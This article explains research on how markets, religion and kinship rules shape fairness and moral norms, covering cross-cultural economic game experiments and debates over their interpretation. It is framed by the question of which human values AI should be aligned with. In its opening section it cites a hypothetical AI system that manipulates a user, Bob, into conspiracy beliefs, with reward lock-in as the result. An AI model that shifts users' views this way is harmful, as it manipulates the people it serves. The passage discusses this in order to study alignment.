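# How markets and kinship institutions have shaped moral psychology, and whether pre-AI values can count as uninfluenced

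## What do market integration, kinship intensity and moral psychology mean?

Moral psychology is the set of motives, emotions and judgements by which people treat acts as right or wrong. It varies between societies. In some, most people would refuse to lie in court for a friend, while in others many would be ashamed to refuse. Over the past few decades, anthropologists, economists and psychologists have tried to trace part of this variation to the institutions people grow up under. Some of this research studies markets, and some studies kinship, particularly the marriage rules of the medieval Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church.

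This research bears on a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences and values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) start from the premise that values are neither fixed nor universal, and warn that personal AI assistants may influence their users' values. If that happens, would it be acceptable for developers to align AI with the values people held before?

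Whether values held before AI are a sound target for AI systems depends on where those values came from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. If the system always serves Bob's initial preferences and he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, it does not try to change his views. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses it, the same rule makes the system feed him conspiracy theories permanently, which the paper calls reward lock-in. A preference is therefore not a sound target just because it came first, and markets and churches were shaping human values long before anyone built an AI system. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system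 should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which its builders might want to ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, and the study found this hard to work out for individuals even with records of their choices over time.

### Norms, strangers and relatives

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow and expect others to follow, such as queuing at a bus stop. If everyone queues, a person who pushes in gets glared at, and if nobody does, a person who waits at the back misses the bus. Either arrangement keeps itself going, which is why *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) treats norms as local equilibria that belong to a group and not to any one member. People have internalised a norm when they follow it even when they don't fear punishment for breaking it. For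 example, a walker who takes eggs from an unattended farm stall on an empty road and pays the full price has internalised a norm of payment.

Moral universalism means applying the same moral concern to strangers as to one's own group. Its opposite is particularism. A shopkeeper who gives credit to her cousin and to a newcomer on the same terms acts as a universalist, while one who gives credit only to family acts as a particularist. Particularism is also a morality, centred on loyalty, and a particularist may think it disloyal to treat a cousin like a stranger. Researchers often measure where people stand between the two with the passenger's dilemma, which asks whether they would lie in court to help a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian. A related term, impersonal prosociality, covers fairness, trust and cooperation towards strangers, such as giving blood without payment to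 an unknown patient.

WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. The typical WEIRD participant in psychology research is an American undergraduate. *Beyond WEIRD* (2020), a review of the decade after Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the label, reports that Americans make up 70 per cent of participants in psychology and are often outliers even among Western populations. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan meant the label as a reminder that such participants are unrepresentative of humanity, but many readers have taken it to mean that the world divides into two uniform groups.

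### Market integration and kinship intensity

Market integration is how far a household or community depends on buying and selling. Henrich and colleagues measured it as the percentage of a household's calories that are bought rather than grown, hunted or fished. A family that eats its own rice and buys only oil and sugar, which supply a fifth of its calories, scores 20 per cent. Across the 15 populations in their study, the average ranged from 0 among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to 100 in the Ghanaian city of Accra and in Missouri. They averaged household scores within each community, partly because norms belong to groups and partly because what one family buys varies from day to day. The measure is practical but somewhat crude. A farmer who sells all her coffee to strangers but eats her own maize gets a low score, although she may bargain every week.

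Kinship intensity is how tightly a society binds people into family networks. In a society with intensive kinship, a bride and groom might be cousins whose fathers are brothers. Their clan arranged the match and owns its land jointly. The couple will live in their grandfather's compound, their children will belong to the father's line, and most of the people they meet in a week will be relatives. In a society without intensive kinship, a couple might meet at work, set up house alone in a town where neither grew up, and count his relatives and hers equally as family.

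To put numbers on this contrast, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, built a Kinship Intensity Index from five features of a society:

- a preference for marriage between cousins
- norms that allow a man several wives
- extended families that live together
- descent through the father's side alone or the mother's side alone
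- clans that cluster in one locality, or communities whose members marry only each other

Clans often own land jointly, but the index does not include land ownership. The data come from the Ethnographic Atlas, which describes 1,291 populations as they were before industrialisation, on average around 1900. Because these descriptions are old, Schulz and colleagues also compiled twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage, which show how families married only decades before psychologists tested their descendants.

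Cousin marriage matters so much in this literature because it strengthens ties within a family instead of creating ties between families. When a woman marries a stranger, two unconnected families become in-laws, but when she marries her father's brother's son, her father-in-law is her uncle and no new family comes in. Relatives can still matter where kinship intensity scores are low. Mobile hunter-gatherers, for example, tend to maintain what anthropologists call extensive ties over great distances and rely on them when a local disaster strikes. In medieval Europe, by contrast, the Western Church forbade cousin marriage, polygamy, legal adoption and related practices, a set of rules Henrich calls the Marriage and Family Program.

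### What the economic games measure

People can call themselves fair without giving anything up, so researchers use economic games, experiments where people divide or risk real money under fixed rules.

The dictator game is the simplest. Two anonymous players are given a sum of money, the stake, and player 1 decides how much of it to give to player 2. The game then ends, so player 2 cannot retaliate, and a gift is probably the cleanest available measure of an internalised concern for fairness. But it is only one choice, and it cannot show whether player 1 gave out of fairness or out of worry about what the experimenter would think.

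In the ultimatum game, player 2 can refuse player 1's offer. Before player 2 heard the offer, Henrich and colleagues asked which amounts he or she would accept, from zero upwards in steps of 10 per cent. If player 2 had accepted the amount player 1 actually offered, both were paid accordingly; if not, both got nothing. A player who cared only about money would take any positive amount, so a refusal measures willingness to punish at one's own expense. The researchers used the refusals to work out each player's minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer the player would accept. Someone who rejects offers of 0 and 10 per cent and accepts everything higher has a minimum of 20 per cent.

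The offers are harder to interpret, because they can reflect both fairness and fear of rejection. Suppose the stake is 100 dollars and player 1 is wholly selfish. If she believes that an offer of 10 has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and an offer of 40 a 95 per cent chance, she expects 54 dollars from offering 10 (0.6 × 90) and 57 from offering 40 (0.95 × 60), so she offers 40. If she comes to believe that an offer of 10 has an 80 per cent chance, she expects 72 dollars from it and switches to it, although she is as selfish as before. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, makes this objection to studies that infer a change in preferences from a change in offers. He cites a field experiment by Abigail Barr in Zimbabwe, where resettled villagers with much better access to markets offered more than villagers who had stayed put. Barr showed that the resettled villagers were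 also less certain what their partners would accept, which gave them another reason to offer more.

The third-party punishment game adds a bystander. Player 1 divides the stake with player 2, who makes no decisions, while player 3 holds a separate sum worth half the stake. Player 3 may spend a fifth of that sum to punish player 1, who then loses three times the amount spent. For example, if the stake is 100 dollars and player 1 gives away 10, player 3 holds 50 and can pay 10 to cut player 1's remaining 90 dollars to 60.

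| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| With punishment | 60 | 10 | 40 |

The punishment costs players 1 and 3 a combined 40 dollars, and player 2 gains nothing. A player 3 who cared only about money would never pay for it. The game therefore isolates the willingness to enforce a norm on someone else's behalf, although player 1's offer again reflects both fairness and a guess about the threat of punishment.

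Researchers measure cooperation in a group with a different design, the public goods game. In the version that Schulz and colleagues use, four strangers each receive a fixed sum and may put any part of it into a common project. The experimenter raises the total by 60 per cent and divides it equally among the four. If each has 20 dollars and all contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 dollars to 128 and each player ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing, the pot grows from 60 dollars to 96, and the three contributors end up with 24 each while the fourth has 44. Each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the player who gave it, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. But a player who gives little may either not care about the group or care and expect the others to cheat. In a variant, players can also pay to take money away from one another.

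The die-roll task measures honesty. A student alone in a cubicle rolls a die and reports the number. Reports of one to five earn money in proportion, and a six earns nothing. Nobody else sees the roll, so researchers cannot tell which individuals lied, but an honest group should report a three, four or five about half the time. If 70 per cent of a large group report one of these, at least 40 per cent of those who rolled a one, two or six must have lied, since half the group plus 40 per cent of the other half makes 70 per cent. Because researchers can detect dishonesty only across a group, participants have less reason to try to impress them. The national results correlate strongly with measures of corruption. One limitation of the cross-country data is that all the participants were students.

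Nearly all these experiments share some limits. Players may doubt that they are truly anonymous. Playing for cash with a nameless partner also brings out norms for dealing with outsiders, so a person who keeps most of the stake may still share food with neighbours every day. In a review of research on social preferences, Fehr and Charness (2024) accept that the standard games capture essential parts of real dealings, but point out that reputation, merit and the loss of anonymity must be added if experimenters want to study those factors. Wording can also affect choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the odds are identical, and conclude that measuring a preference partly creates it.

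### Galton's problem

Comparisons between societies face Galton's problem, named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Societies that share ancestors or borders are not independent cases, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

Imagine ten villages. Five trade at markets and treat strangers fairly, and five do neither. If a coin toss decided whether each village was fair, the chance that fairness would match trade in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. That would be strong support for a link if the villages were independent. But suppose all five trading villages descend from one port, whose settlers brought both habits with them, and the other five descend from one highland settlement. Then there are only two independent cases, and the chance of a match is 1 in 4.

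Statistical corrections help up to a point. Henrich and colleagues added a variable for each continent to compare societies within the same continent, and adjusted their margins of error because people at the same site tend to be alike. But four of their 15 populations live in Kenya, and a variable for Africa cannot account for what those four have borrowed from each other. Schulz and colleagues used margins of error that allow for distance and shared history between nations, and also compared regions within the same country.

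### Montesquieu and Marx on commerce

People were arguing about whether trade improves or spoils us long before any of these experiments. Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, thought it improves us. In *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (in a 2024 translation), part of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), he called it almost a general rule that "everywhere that there is commerce, there are gentle morals", and he credited trade with spreading knowledge of how other nations live. An older translation, which Liberty Fund reproduces, has "agreeable manners" instead. The French word, *mœurs*, covers both morals and manners, but trade could improve one without the other. A stallholder may be civil only because he wants his customer back next week, in which case trade has improved his manners but not his morals.

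Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in *The Communist Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie, the class that owns capital, had left no tie between people but "naked self-interest". Carpenter follows the economist Albert Hirschman in treating the civilising and corrosive views of markets as rival theories. In the civilising view, specialisation means that nobody can produce everything they need, so people must deal with each other repeatedly, and those who behave badly lose their partners. In the corrosive view, markets make dealings anonymous and competitive, and habits of looking after the community give way to habits of looking after oneself.

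Both theories imply that preferences are endogenous, meaning that the institutions people live under partly produce them. The idea is old in economics, but Carpenter notes that it has had little effect on economic theory, which mostly takes tastes as given. He also separates anonymity from competition, which the old dispute treated as one thing. A dozen sellers at a village market may compete for customers they have known all their lives, while a petrol station on an empty motorway serves strangers and has no rival nearby.

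## Are people fairer to strangers where markets are more developed?

On average, people are fairer to strangers where markets are more developed, at least in anonymous games played for cash. A team of anthropologists and economists found a link between markets and fair offers in two rounds of experiments, each in 15 societies. Communities that buy more of their food give strangers a larger share of the money. But most of the evidence comes from comparing societies. Researchers who compared villages or individuals within a single society have often found a weak link or none, and they disagree about why.

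### The first project

Until the mid-1990s nearly everyone who had played the ultimatum game was a university student. Students in Pittsburgh, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake on average, and most often an even split. In 1996 Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who farm by slash and burn in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average, and the most common offer was 15 per cent. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, yet the players who received them refused only one. When Henrich repeated the procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48 per cent.

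To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, 12 field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a longer account. The societies included foragers, slash-and-burn farmers, herders and settled smallholders. The 564 pairs played for stakes worth at least a day's local wage. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, the anthropologist Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages, because playing for cash might have looked like gambling.

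Average offers ranged from about 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in Lamalera. Refusal rates varied just as widely.

| Society | Mean offer (%) | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48 | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44 | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43 | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 13 of 55 |
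| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26 | 1 of 21 |

People in all 15 societies played as if they cared about more than money. In about half of the societies, the players who received offers accepted nearly all of them, as a money-maximiser would, but the players who made the offers still gave away far more than the smallest possible amount. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), a modelling paper that draws on several meta-analyses, also reports that purely self-interested play is consistently absent from experiments across societies.

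Generous offers might still come from caution, which was Carpenter's objection to studies of this kind. Henrich and colleagues therefore used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned the proposer most. The average offer was higher than this in nearly every society where they could make the estimate, and clearly higher in about half of them. Ordinary dislike of risk could not explain the gap. It could account for the offers of the Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe, only if players valued a gamble worth 4.50 dollars on average at 4 cents. But a player who did not know the odds of refusal and feared the worst could have made such offers for selfish reasons. The Machiguenga's average offer of 26 per cent was just above the 25 per cent that an extreme pessimist would have chosen, and the same is true of several other groups. The dictator game removes this problem, but the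 team ran it in only three societies. The Tsimane gave 32 per cent, the Orma 31 and the Hadza 20, whereas the most common gift among students is nothing.

### Ranking societies by trade and teamwork

The team expected people to share more where they work with non-relatives to make a living, because a crew that catches a whale needs rules for dividing it. They also expected people to share more where they trade often, because trade gives people practice in general rules for dealing with strangers. To rank the societies on cooperation and then on trade, the field researchers stood in a line. Each compared the people they had studied with the people their neighbours in the line had studied, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. The rankings were subjective, as the team acknowledged, and the researchers who made them had also run the games.

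For the 2005 analysis they averaged the ranks for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity into one market index. With offers in per cent of the stake, the line that best fits the data is:

mean offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoff to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market index)

The Machiguenga score 1 for cooperation and 4.5 on the market index, so the formula predicts an offer of 26.1 + 2.1 + 5.4 = 33.6 per cent. They offered 26. For Lamalera, which scores 7 and 9, it predicts 26.1 + 14.7 + 10.8 = 51.6 per cent, and the actual offer was 57. Together the two measures explain 47 per cent of the variation between the societies' average offers, after adjusting for the number of predictors. The 2001 report, which used a ranking for market exchange alone, gave 68 per cent, so the fit depends a lot on how the analyst sets up the comparison.

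Across the 15 societies, the ranking for market exchange correlated at 0.91 with political complexity and at 0.93 with anonymity, meaning how much people deal with strangers. Societies that traded more also tended to be bigger, and with so few cases the team could not tell which of these features mattered.

Within a society, the keenest traders mostly did not make the largest offers, which is evidence against the idea that trading itself makes people fairer. Wage workers made no larger offers than their neighbours in six societies, and clearly offered more only among the Orma. The Machiguenga who gave more land to cash crops offered somewhat more, but the evidence was marginal. Age, sex, schooling and wealth seldom predicted offers either, but the group a player belonged to did. Markets may change the norms of a whole community, so that a farmer who never goes to market picks up the same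 habits from her neighbours. Or markets may not be the cause, since a society whose members already treat strangers fairly might well find it easier to trade. The team said that they could not establish the direction of causality.

### Odd cases and everyday customs

Some results had little to do with markets. The Au and the Gnau, who live in neighbouring villages in Papua New Guinea, often offered more than half of the stake, and recipients refused these offers about as often as low ones. In much of New Guinea, a person who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, must repay it at a time and in a form that the giver may choose, and owes the giver deference until then. A large, unexpected gift is therefore alarming, and players raised with this custom may have brought the same worry to the game.

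Customs of sharing food also seem to have carried over into the game. An Aché hunter in Paraguay leaves his kill outside the camp for others to find and takes no share, while the other households divide the meat equally. Among Aché proposers, 79 per cent offered half or 40 per cent, and another 16 per cent offered more than half. The Hadza share meat too, but reluctantly. Some hunters wait outside the camp until dark so they can sneak meat into their own shelter, and those who fail to share face gossip and ostracism. Hadza players made low offers and refused many of them.

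These readings are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results, and someone who knows a society well can find a custom to match almost any outcome. If the Hadza had offered half, their meat-sharing would have explained that too. The Orma provide a better test. When they played a public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot, they at once called it "the harambee game", after the *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road. Custom requires richer households to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma did give more in the public goods game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which nobody likened to a harambee. Players therefore seem to have followed the rule for whatever familiar situation a game reminded them of. If so, a low offer in one game does not show that somebody is ungenerous in general, and a people can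 make high offers for reasons unrelated to trade.

### The second project

The second round, which Henrich and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010, fixed several weaknesses of the first. The team kept five of the earlier populations, added ten new ones and replaced the ranking of market exchange with the percentage of calories that households buy. They recruited random samples of adults, totaling 2,148 people, set every stake at one day's local wage and paid a further fifth of that for turning up. They instructed and tested each player alone before the game. They did not deceive players, whereas some researchers in the first project had made up low offers to see who would refuse them. They ran the dictator game in all 15 populations.

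They then predicted each player's offer from the average market integration of the player's community, the player's religion (coded as 1 for Christianity or Islam and 0 for a local religion or none), and seven controls: age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. These were the main results, with offers as a percentage of the stake.

| Game | Rise in offer per point of market integration | Rise for a world religion | Predicted gap | Share of individual variation explained |
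|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.17 | 6.4 | 23 | 10% |
| Ultimatum | 0.098 | 10.4 | 20 | 14% |
| Third-party punishment | 0.11 | 0.45 | 11 | 10% |

The gap in the fourth column is between a person in a community that buys none of its food and follows a local religion and a person in a community that buys all of its food and follows a world religion. In the dictator game, 100 points of market integration add 17, at 0.17 each, and the world religion adds 6.4, for a total of 23.4. If the stake is 100 dollars and the first person gives away 25, the model predicts that the second gives away about 48. For comparison, average dictator gifts in the data ranged from 26 per cent of the stake in the least generous population to 47 per cent in the most generous.

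The coefficient for religion is much less certain than the one for market integration. The standard error for market integration is 0.035, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.24, or 10 to 24 points of the gap. The interval for religion is about −1 to 13 points, so the dictator game results alone are consistent with no religious effect.

The gap also comes from comparing different places at one time, and nobody in the study moved from a subsistence village to a market town. The team left out of its regressions the variables that would have accounted for each community's fixed characteristics, because they see norms as belonging to groups and wanted to explain the differences between groups. This choice fits their theory, but it means that any other difference between a Tanzanian camp and a Missouri town that the seven controls miss could explain part of the result.

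### Why 52 per cent and 10 per cent are both right

Market integration accounts for 52 per cent of the variation between the 15 populations' average gifts in the dictator game. The model of individual gifts, which also includes religion and all the controls, explains only 10 per cent of the variation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging removes the differences between neighbours.

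Suppose three people in one village give 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the stake, and three in another give 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The averages are 30 and 40 per cent. If the second village buys more of its food, market integration accounts for the whole difference between the averages. But it accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation among the six people, because gifts vary much more within each village than the averages differ between villages. Someone who knew only a person's village would still guess that person's gift badly.

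In *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues broke down the variation in the second project's games. Only 10.5 per cent of the variation in dictator gifts lies between sites, and another 4.5 per cent lies between communities at the same site. The remaining 85 per cent lies between people in the same community, and market integration cannot explain it because everyone in a community has the same score. If market integration accounts for 52 per cent of the variation between sites, it explains roughly 5 or 6 per cent of all the variation in gifts. Religion, community size and personal traits plausibly account for most of the rest of the 10 per cent that the model explains.

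The 52 per cent also comes from only fifteen averages. It is the square of a correlation of 0.72, which has a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 1.0, so the share of the variation could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. Market integration does go together with fairness across these populations, but the estimate of how closely is very imprecise.

### Community size and punishment

Henrich and colleagues also predicted that larger communities would rely more on people who are willing to punish a stranger for unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. In a hamlet of 50 people, everyone soon hears about a cheat and can stop helping him, but in a town of 5,000, the news does not reach most of the people he deals with.

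The results fit this prediction in both games that allow punishment. With the other variables held at their averages, the model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer rises from zero in a community of 50 people to an even split in a community of 5,000. The sampled communities ranged from 20 to 4,600 people, so the prediction for 5,000 is a slight extrapolation. The team left Accra out of this analysis because they had recruited players there through small businesses, and a firm with 44 employees is not a community in the same sense as a village.

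Market integration was consistently linked with giving more to strangers, but not with punishing people who give too little. Punishment was linked with community size instead. In the third-party game, market integration made no difference to punishment. In the ultimatum game, people in more marketised communities were, if anything, willing to accept lower offers, but only when the analysis also included community size. The second project could separate the effects of market integration and community size better than the first because the two were less closely correlated across its populations. The Orma buy 72 per cent of their calories and live in communities of about 125 people, while the Gusii, who farm in the Kenyan highlands, buy 28 per cent and live in communities of about 4,000.

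### New Guinea, religion and the fear of refusal

The Au fit the market account poorly. They buy only 1 per cent of their calories, yet they made fairly generous offers in both projects. The researchers added another people from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, to the second project to see whether the Au were unique, and found that the Sursurunga also offered more than their market integration predicts.

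Two of the 15 populations are from New Guinea, which over-represents the region, so the team also reran the comparison with one of them left out. Market integration accounts for 52 per cent of the variation between populations in the full sample, 58 per cent without the Sursurunga and 71 per cent without the Au. Dropping one of the two is reasonable, but there is no obvious reason to drop one rather than the other, so the full-sample figure is safer to quote. The New Guinea cases also show that markets are not necessary for generous offers to an anonymous partner.

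The finding on religion is much weaker. In eight of the 15 populations every participant reported a world religion, and among the Hadza nobody did, so much of the comparison depends on the Hadza and a few other groups. When the team added a variable for each continent, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, while the effect of market integration remained. They call any conclusion about religion tentative. These data are better grounds for relying on the estimate of about 17 points for markets than on the 6.4 points for religion.

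Carpenter's objection has less force against the second project than against the first. The market coefficient was largest in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse a gift. The team also added each population's average minimum acceptable offer to the models for the ultimatum and third-party games, and the coefficients for market integration did not change. They should have shrunk if people in market societies offered more only because they expected refusals or punishment. Average offers also usually fell when the team added a bystander with the power to punish, which fits badly with the idea that fear drives offers. Henrich and colleagues could not explain why offers fell.

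### What the games measure in small societies

Henrich and colleagues used cash and anonymity because these bring out a player's norms for dealing with outsiders. Everyone in their sample wants cash, if only to buy salt, sugar and steel, but paying somebody in cash often signals that neither party wants a lasting relationship. Anonymity removes the clues a player would normally use to decide how to treat someone, such as whether the person is a cousin, a creditor or a chief. In an essay on the website Evonomics, Henrich calls the remaining norms "market norms" and distinguishes them from generosity to family and loyalty to friends. On his account, a villager who keeps most of the money is favouring her own family and network over a stranger.

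The second project therefore found only that people in marketised communities treat strangers more equally in a cash transaction, which is much of what a market requires of them. It did not find that they are kinder in general, or that they do more for people they know.

The games may also predict little about behaviour outside them. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016) reports that earlier studies using anonymous dictator and ultimatum games found little correspondence with real cooperation in small-scale societies, although researchers have reported one in large industrial societies. In the paper's adapted games, players shared resources with people they could identify, as hunter-gatherers do every day, and their choices matched their cooperation in real life. An anonymous game may therefore be a fair test of habits in Missouri but a poor one in a Hadza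 camp, where hardly anybody is anonymous, in which case some of the gap between the two places comes from the test itself.

Players might also doubt that their choices were secret, especially when they had known the researcher for years. Henrich and colleagues ran some sessions in which even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what, and concluded that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain their main findings. They also found that how well players understood the rules had no measurable effect. In the first project, offers had no consistent relation to how long the researchers had known the community.

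### Comparisons within a single society

Comparing villages of one people keeps language, history and much of the surrounding economy constant, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different societies. The anthropologist Michael Gurven made this kind of comparison among the Tsimane, who live in small communities along rivers in the Bolivian Amazon. Their shop goods, medicines and wage work all come from one town, San Borja, so travel time along the river shows roughly how much contact each village has with the market. Henrich and colleagues report that Gurven ran the ultimatum game and a public goods game in five villages at different distances from San Borja. Distance made no difference in either game, and neither did a person's wage work or command of Spanish once he had allowed for other traits. The best predictor of how people played was which village they lived in. A later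 study in nine Tsimane communities also found that the village mattered.

The Tsimane result is evidence against a simple version of the market theory, in which people become a little fairer with each increase in market integration. But the Tsimane are one society, and all their villages may lie below the level of trade at which norms begin to change. The second project put average market integration at 7 per cent for the Tsimane and 72 per cent for the Orma, where the result was the opposite. Jean Ensminger, the anthropologist who worked with the Orma, found that market integration accounted for much of the difference in ultimatum offers between their communities, even after she controlled for several demographic variables.

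Zimbabwe comes closer to an experiment, because land reform in the 1980s moved some Shona families to new villages while others stayed put. In the first project, the resettled villagers offered 45 per cent and the others 41 per cent. Carpenter wrote that the resettled villagers had much better access to markets, but Henrich and colleagues say the move reshuffled and reduced kin ties, and the first project gave all the Shona the same market score. The higher offers are therefore weak evidence about markets. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* (2013) reanalyses the choices of 234 of these villagers with a model that separates concern for fairness from plain mistakes, and estimates a positive concern for fairness. But the model assumes that players correctly anticipate their partners' behaviour, apart from random errors. Barr had found that the resettled villagers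 were less certain what their partners would accept, and the model cannot test whether that uncertainty produced the higher offers.

Groups within the same society can also differ when markets play no part. The Hadza buy none of their food, yet in the first project those in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in the small camps 27. These differences existed even though families move between camps all the time. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues later found that contributions to a public goods game varied much more between Hadza camps than within them, and that people who gave similar amounts were more likely to have social ties with each other. Perhaps the camps differ because people choose whom they associate with.

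### The Pahari Korwa dispute

Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, used this kind of variation to criticise earlier cross-cultural studies. They argued that most had sampled one population per society, and so had confused culture with environment. If people in a forest village play differently from another people in a village on a plain, the reason could be their customs, the land, the size of the village or the age of its inhabitants. Lamba and Mace ran games in many communities of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, including a public goods game for money and another game with salt. Behaviour differed between communities even though they shared a culture. Age and the number of guests a person had invited to a festival predicted contributions of money, while community size and a person's number of adult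 sisters predicted behaviour with salt.

Henrich and colleagues replied that the criticism of their sampling was wrong, because eight of the 15 sites in the first project and 11 of the 16 they count in the second had more than one community. They also split the variation in the second project's game results into differences between sites and differences between communities at the same site.

| Measure | Between sites | Between communities within a site |
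|---|---|---|
| Dictator offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party game offers | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Minimum acceptable offer, ultimatum | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Minimum acceptable offer, third-party | 37.9% | 2.8% |

In every row, sites differ from one another much more than communities at the same site do. Lamba and Mace had found that 4 per cent of the variation in money contributions lay between communities, and they treated this as comparable to the 12 per cent that the first project found between groups in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues objected that the second figure is three times the first and that the two games are not equivalent. Among the Tsimane, for example, village differences made up 27 per cent of the variation in the public goods game but only 13 per cent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues also objected that Lamba and Mace had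 tried dozens of variables, and that those that predicted behaviour with money did not predict behaviour with salt.

The reply is convincing on the sampling and the numbers, but it does not settle whether the differences between sites are cultural, because sites differ in climate, livelihood and village size as well as in customs. Henrich and colleagues accept that norms can evolve in response to local conditions, so they do not count a link between behaviour and environment as evidence against norms. That may be right, but it means the two sides would often predict the same data. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing neighbouring peoples who live on the same land but have different customs, and the first project included a few such cases. In Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua live in one village and often intermarry. The researchers paired them with each other at random,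 so both faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25 per cent. Custom seems to matter a great deal here, though the estimate is rough, with about 15 proposers on each side. In Mongolia, by contrast, Kazakh and Torguud herders have very different histories but made almost the same offers.

Kinship, which resettlement also changed in Zimbabwe, is another possible explanation. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* (2015) describes games with 720 people in 36 villages that differ in how often women move away when they marry, which affects how many of a person's neighbours are relatives. Cooperation in the games was related to these marriage patterns. The second project controlled for household and community size, but not for who was related to whom. Villages that buy most of their food may also be villages where fewer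 neighbours are kin. If so, some of the 17 points attributed to markets in the model may be due to kinship.

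## How can an economic institution change what people value?

An economic institution can change people's values by changing how they see a situation, what rewards they get, whom they deal with, what work they do and whom they learn from. The economist Samuel Bowles set out these five channels in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) because writers since Adam Smith and Karl Marx had asserted, without explaining how, that markets shape character. He warned that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. Economists have studied cases in which a lottery, a court dispute or a border decided who came under an institution. These cases are better evidence of causation than comparisons between villages that differ in many ways. They suggest that opinions can change within weeks, and that views people acquire under one economic system can outlive it by decades.

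### Preferences, beliefs and incentives

Bowles uses "preference" for any of a person's lasting reasons for acting, such as a taste for ice cream, a habit, an addiction or a rule never to lie. People act on preferences and beliefs together. A woman takes aspirin because she dislikes pain and believes the pill relieves it. If she learns that her pills are chalk, she stops taking them, but she dislikes pain as much as before.

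An institution can likewise change what people do without changing what they value. In the central highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century, households owed their village a quota of labour on roads, irrigation and other common projects. Then many villagers found work in distant mines and began to send cash home instead of working on the projects. Richer peasants, who could now sell their crops far away, depended less on their neighbours. The village could no longer enforce the duty, and the practice declined. Bowles takes the case from the historian Florencia Mallon.

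A farmer in a village near a mine might stop helping to mend the irrigation channels for different reasons. The mine's wage may have made a day of unpaid work too expensive, which is a change in his incentives. He may expect his neighbours to stay away, so that his own work would be wasted, which is a change in his beliefs. Or he may no longer feel that he owes the village anything. His behaviour is the same in all three cases, but only in the last have his preferences changed.

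Bowles's test for changed values is whether the new behaviour carries over into situations unlike the one that produced it. If the farmer comes back to the channels when the mine closes, the wage was probably keeping him away. If he comes back when he hears that his neighbours are going, his expectations of them were the obstacle. If he stays at home even after both, and has also stopped lending tools, his values have probably changed. Researchers can therefore withdraw an incentive and watch what people do next, ask people what they expect of others, or test them on something unrelated to the institution. But removing an institution rarely restores the conditions that came before it. The farmer may come home from the mine with savings, and neighbours who remember his absence may treat him coldly.

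### Bowles's five channels

Markets change how people interpret a situation, an effect psychologists call framing. In the usual ultimatum and dictator games, the experimenter picks player 1 at random and asks that player to divide the money. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues instead had some players earn the role by winning a trivia quiz, and described the game to them as an exchange with prices. These players offered significantly less in both games. Bowles thinks the market setting brought out a self-interested side that they already had, and that people from societies without markets may have it too.

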